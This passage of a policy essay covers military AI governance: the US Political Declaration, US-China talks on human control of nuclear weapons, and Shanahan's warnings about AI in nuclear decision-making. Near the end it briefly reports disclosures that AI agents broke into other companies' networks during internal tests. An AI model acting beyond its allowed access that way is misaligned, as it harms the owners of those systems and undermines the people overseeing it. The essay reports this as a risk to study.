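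Pathways to Action also leaves out human control of nuclear weapons. This did not surprise RSIS, which thinks nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Depp had blamed states without nuclear weapons for the same omission from the Declaration. Each explanation may be right for the document it addresses, but the RSIS one is too sweeping, because the United States had accepted the nuclear paragraph in Seoul. RSIS has better support from a 2025 UN vote, in which every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on Mexico's proposed resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

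RSIS saw no sign of a fourth summit. In 2026 the UN held its own discussions, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as a new forum for the subject. Even so, that July the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged Washington and Beijing to talk to each other, according to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026). By November the Trump administration, which had turned away from the multilateral texts, was promoting a bilateral one. The treasury secretary counted it among the main achievements of Donald Trump's trip to Asia, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

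### The case for and against voluntary norms

Depp supported the Declaration but accepted that a text endorsed only by countries that already agree "does little to change behavior". He therefore wanted American diplomats to seek endorsements from undecided countries, especially in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Their support also mattered to him because the United States may want to base autonomous systems in countries such as the Philippines, and an ally that considers those systems unsafe may refuse to work with them.

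Much of what the Declaration recommends is useful whatever China does, since a navy that tests its uncrewed boats properly will have fewer accidents with them. China's absence matters far more to whether each side believes the other is being careful.

Campaigners for a treaty were scathing about the Declaration. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Most states in those talks wanted binding rules, according to the law journal note, but the talks work by consensus and the United States was among the opponents. A treaty would have more force than the Declaration, but it would not necessarily have more Chinese support, and it would need some way of checking compliance.

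*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that each party verifies its own compliance with today's commitments, but that checks by several parties are essential for military systems. It suggests that limits on computing power might be enforceable if research shows that computing power corresponds closely enough to the risks of military AI. Such limits could work for the largest models, but they seem less promising for a drone that hunts radars, whose software may need only a small chip.

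Shanahan has not taken a clear side. He did not mention the Declaration in his Senate testimony, a month after its relaunch, and instead proposed talks beginning with the United States and China. He seems to have made no public remarks on the REAIM summits. His endnote supports the critics on one point, that governments have agreed to less than they appear to have. But in the same article he warns that states will be more likely to put AI into nuclear command if there are no agreements or "established international norms" against it, which implies that he thinks norms have some effect. He also wanted the nuclear questions discussed in "broader international forums" as well as between rivals, and he thought a formal ban on AI launching nuclear weapons was unlikely in the near term. These remarks suggest that he is closer to Depp than to the treaty campaigners, with the major caveat that the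 Declaration does not mention the weapons that worry him most.

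## Nuclear decisions and the return of official talks, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a non-binding agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, by the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), quotes this wording from the White House account of the meeting.

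Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had reached the same principle before the two presidents did. This is weak evidence that the experts influenced the leaders, because the 2022 working paper and the Seoul Blueprint had already spread the idea widely. It does show that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle, which an American official would want to know before proposing it to Beijing. It is unclear whether any official used that knowledge. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, discussed how the governments reached the agreement, which the piece describes as "only the starting point".

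### What leaders believe

Shanahan took much the same view in his September 2025 article for *Arms Control Today*. He welcomed the Lima agreement but thought it drew attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI can give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. A president with complete control over the decision to launch could still order a launch in response to something that never happened. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is also among the gravest dangers, but he considered it "well understood and relatively easy to proscribe".

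The article distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, which in American doctrine includes planning and monitoring the situation as well as making the decision. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the equipment, procedures and people that carry out NC2. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. A rule about NC3 alone would therefore miss most of the places where an error might start.

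In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect use was "all but certain". A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already under way. The two accounts may rest on different definitions of a nuclear system.

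Calling a ban on automated launch "relatively easy" is probably too optimistic. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to launch is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but it is easier to believe if a machine controls the launch and the leader can't have second thoughts. That might appeal to a state that feels weak. A ban would also be hard to word, because governments have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human in the loop", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). An officer with ninety seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is in the loop, but may have little control over the decision. Shanahan's main point still holds, because even a perfect ban would not protect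 a leader from a false warning.

Shanahan does not think all nuclear uses of AI are dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes him as writing that AI in nuclear command "will introduce destabilizing dynamics", but in the original he attributes that view to other scholars. His own, narrower view is that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. He expects AI to be very useful in warhead design and in keeping weapons safe and secure, so he may be closer to Heritage than the quotation suggests.

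### How an error could reach a president

Shanahan names four sources of danger: errors that cascade between systems, AI in conventional forces and intelligence, generative AI in written assessments, and AI agents. A hypothetical example shows how they might combine.

Suppose an American image classifier searches satellite pictures of a rival's roads for mobile missile launchers. Of the 10,000 vehicles in the pictures, 10 are launchers and the rest are ordinary lorries, and the classifier identifies each type correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will find nearly all the launchers, but it will also flag about 100 lorries. Only about one alarm in eleven will be real, which is tolerable as long as everyone who uses the alarms knows it.

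One night the classifier flags six lorries in a construction convoy as possible missile launchers. A language model drafting the morning intelligence summary writes that "six launchers have left their garrison". A warning system combines the summary with a rise in radio traffic, which is due to an exercise, and raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. The president's briefing then cites both imagery and the warning system as evidence of preparations for a launch. The warning system's estimate rests largely on the same six lorries, so the two sources are less independent than they appear.

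This is the kind of cascade Shanahan has in mind, in which a small mistake grows as it passes between connected systems. Automation bias makes it worse, especially under extreme pressure. An adversary could also start a cascade on purpose, for instance with a faked recording of a political leader. He is just as wary of people who dismiss machines in favour of instinct. After a hundred false alarms, for example, an analyst may well ignore a real one.

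Shanahan sees a related danger in emergent behaviour, the unpredictable, unprogrammed results that arise when several relatively simple components interact. Testing each model separately may not reveal these results, and he says no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. He therefore considers wargames and exercises essential but insufficient.

The classifier in the example would probably belong to a conventional intelligence programme. Shanahan mentions Project Maven's computer vision models as one way AI could influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system. He is particularly worried that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see. The president in the example has no reason to ask about the classifier's error rate because the briefing doesn't mention it.

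A better classifier would reduce the false alarms but create another problem. States rely on mobile launchers and submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably find them, their owner would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the incentive to strike first would grow.

Shanahan thought in 2025 that language models were arguably a "more immediate and underestimated risk" than people assumed, because they seemed so remote from nuclear weapons. In September of that year, he judged even the most advanced models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but one of his reasons is less affected by that progress. States have used nuclear weapons in only two attacks and have seriously considered using them in few crises, so even a very capable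 model has little real experience to learn from.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a real incident occurred that was fairly similar to the made-up one. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), that an intelligence report had wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

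The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Biddle's headline overstates the incident, since boarding a ship is not a war and nobody was considering nuclear weapons. But the incident fits Shanahan's argument well. A human analyst was using the model, which had no authority over any weapon, yet its output nearly led to a forcible confrontation between two nuclear powers.

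### From unreliable models to persuasive ones

The last of Shanahan's four concerns in 2025 was AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions of their own. He thought their military use "highly likely" but still in the future. He warned that enforcing limits on agents would be much harder than directing them towards a task. In the example, an agent that manages reconnaissance might respond to the six false detections by sending a drone for a closer look. The rival notices the drone and moves its real launchers to safety. The classifier then correctly detects moving launchers in the next set of images.

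By the time Shanahan returned to the subject, there was more evidence that limits on agents can fail. Biddle recounts disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their systems had broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. These non-military systems had pursued a task in ways their developers had not expected, as Shanahan feared agents would.

Shanahan spoke at the National Press Club in Washington on 11 September 2026, at an event that the Arms Control Association had announced in *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). In his speech, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he said that developments since his article had "only exacerbated those risks". He asked the audience to remember that the most consequential dangers may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes what commanders believe, and is "increasingly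 taking actions in the world on our behalf". Agents, which had come last in his earlier list, were now part of his main message. That November, *Arms Control Today* published a feature with almost the same title as the speech.

Shanahan also introduced the term "epistemic capture", which he called more insidious than automation bias. He presumably means that people come to depend on a model for their whole picture of a situation and have nothing independent to check it against. If so, his worry about language models has changed somewhat. In 2025 he thought they were too unreliable to trust, but epistemic capture becomes more likely as they improve, because analysts who rarely catch a model in an error will probably stop checking it.

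### What a rival could observe

Shanahan's 2025 article makes four main proposals. National security leaders should, at a minimum, require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Leaders of nuclear states should publicly affirm human control over nuclear weapons. Military and intelligence chiefs should begin detailed studies, including rigorous red teaming, of AI in and around the nuclear system, and update them as the technology changes. Governments and experts should discuss the subject in Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II talks.

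Disclosure could have helped with the Chinese ship, because a commander who knew that a chatbot had assessed the cargo might have asked for a second opinion sooner. But the disclosure would appear in a classified American document, so China would never see it. China could learn at most that the rule existed, which would do little to build its confidence.

A public statement is easy to observe, but a dishonest government can make one without giving anything up. As an example, Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". But in the same passage, Cotton said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". A Chinese planner might find the second remark more informative, and Shanahan himself warns about faster nuclear decisions.

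The studies would be hard to share because a good one lists weaknesses. A government could still announce that it had done a review and describe its scope and methods, much as the 22 testing practices recommend for other military AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct new "fail-safe reviews" that take account of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard American method of assessing the risks, with Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office leading the work. If Washington published an unclassified version, Chinese experts could at least criticise it, and perhaps borrow from it.

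Of Shanahan's four proposals, a rival would directly observe only the talks, because it takes part in them. His list would therefore mainly make each country's own system safer. That is worth doing even if outsiders cannot check it, because a false warning in Washington endangers Beijing too. But it would do little by itself to break the cycle of suspicion he described to the Senate in 2023.

### The official talks of 2026

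Official interest faded for a while after Lima. Shanahan noted in 2025 that the White House's AI Action Plan did not mention further dialogue with China. In Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of national security incidents involving AI.

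Shanahan hoped the Trump–Xi meeting later that month would begin turning the Lima principle into "concrete risk-reduction measures". The leaders agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel, but their governments described the results differently. In the Chinese account that Lonergan quotes, the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and AI "must be kept under human control". The US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents".

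Neither passage mentions military AI. The American label makes the channel's scope less clear, because an accident can happen without anything like superintelligence. The analyst who misidentified the ship's cargo was using a chatbot, and the image classifier in the example above is even simpler. If the channel covers only the most advanced systems, it could exclude the incidents most likely to cause trouble at sea.

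In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu reported. This covers far more than the Lima agreement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because even someone who approves a long list of targets without reading it is involved. By Bessent's account, the two leaders have discussed military AI, but it is less clear that the subject has a regular place in the new dialogue.

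It also matters who attends, because Bessent and He are responsible mainly for economic policy and do not command armed forces. In 2023, Shanahan had asked for defence representatives who had worked with AI themselves. Economic officials can agree to set up a channel, but military officers will have to decide what to report through it, possibly within minutes of an accident.

### Proposals and doubts

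Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than those in other areas of either field. The research centre, based at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Traditional arms control is in poor shape, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that would turn human control from a broad principle into working safeguards.

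Critics doubt that anyone could verify such agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) in Virginia argues that governments make a category error when they treat AI as a class of weapons they can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and says the real competition is over industrial inputs. This is a good argument against a treaty limiting military AI, but a weaker one against a hotline, which doesn't require counting anything.

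Lonergan makes this distinction in her November 2026 analysis. She points out that the new dialogue and incident channel have no enforcement or verification and do not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power. She therefore assesses them as confidence-building measures. This seems the right standard, though it does not solve the problem of the dead pilot. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Washington could have used the channel to blame a chatbot, but Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

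Another doubt is about incentives. NIPP argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. That would be a reason to distrust a Chinese proposal for a pause, but sharing news of accidents does not slow anyone's research. Competition could still undermine the talks. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan aims for the "commanding heights" of science and technology. A government that believes so much is at stake may be reluctant to report an accident that reveals how its best systems fail.

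China's willingness is the hardest thing to judge. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China already recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She adds that China considers AI a possible threat to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. "Human control" may therefore cover political control at home as well as safety in a crisis, and Chinese negotiators could want to spend time on subjects the Americans had not planned to discuss.

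At Lima, China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, two months after declining the broader Seoul wording on "informing" that decision. Shanahan considers the part China accepted relatively easy. He thinks the greater danger lies in the information that reaches leaders before they decide, and the two governments have no agreement on that.
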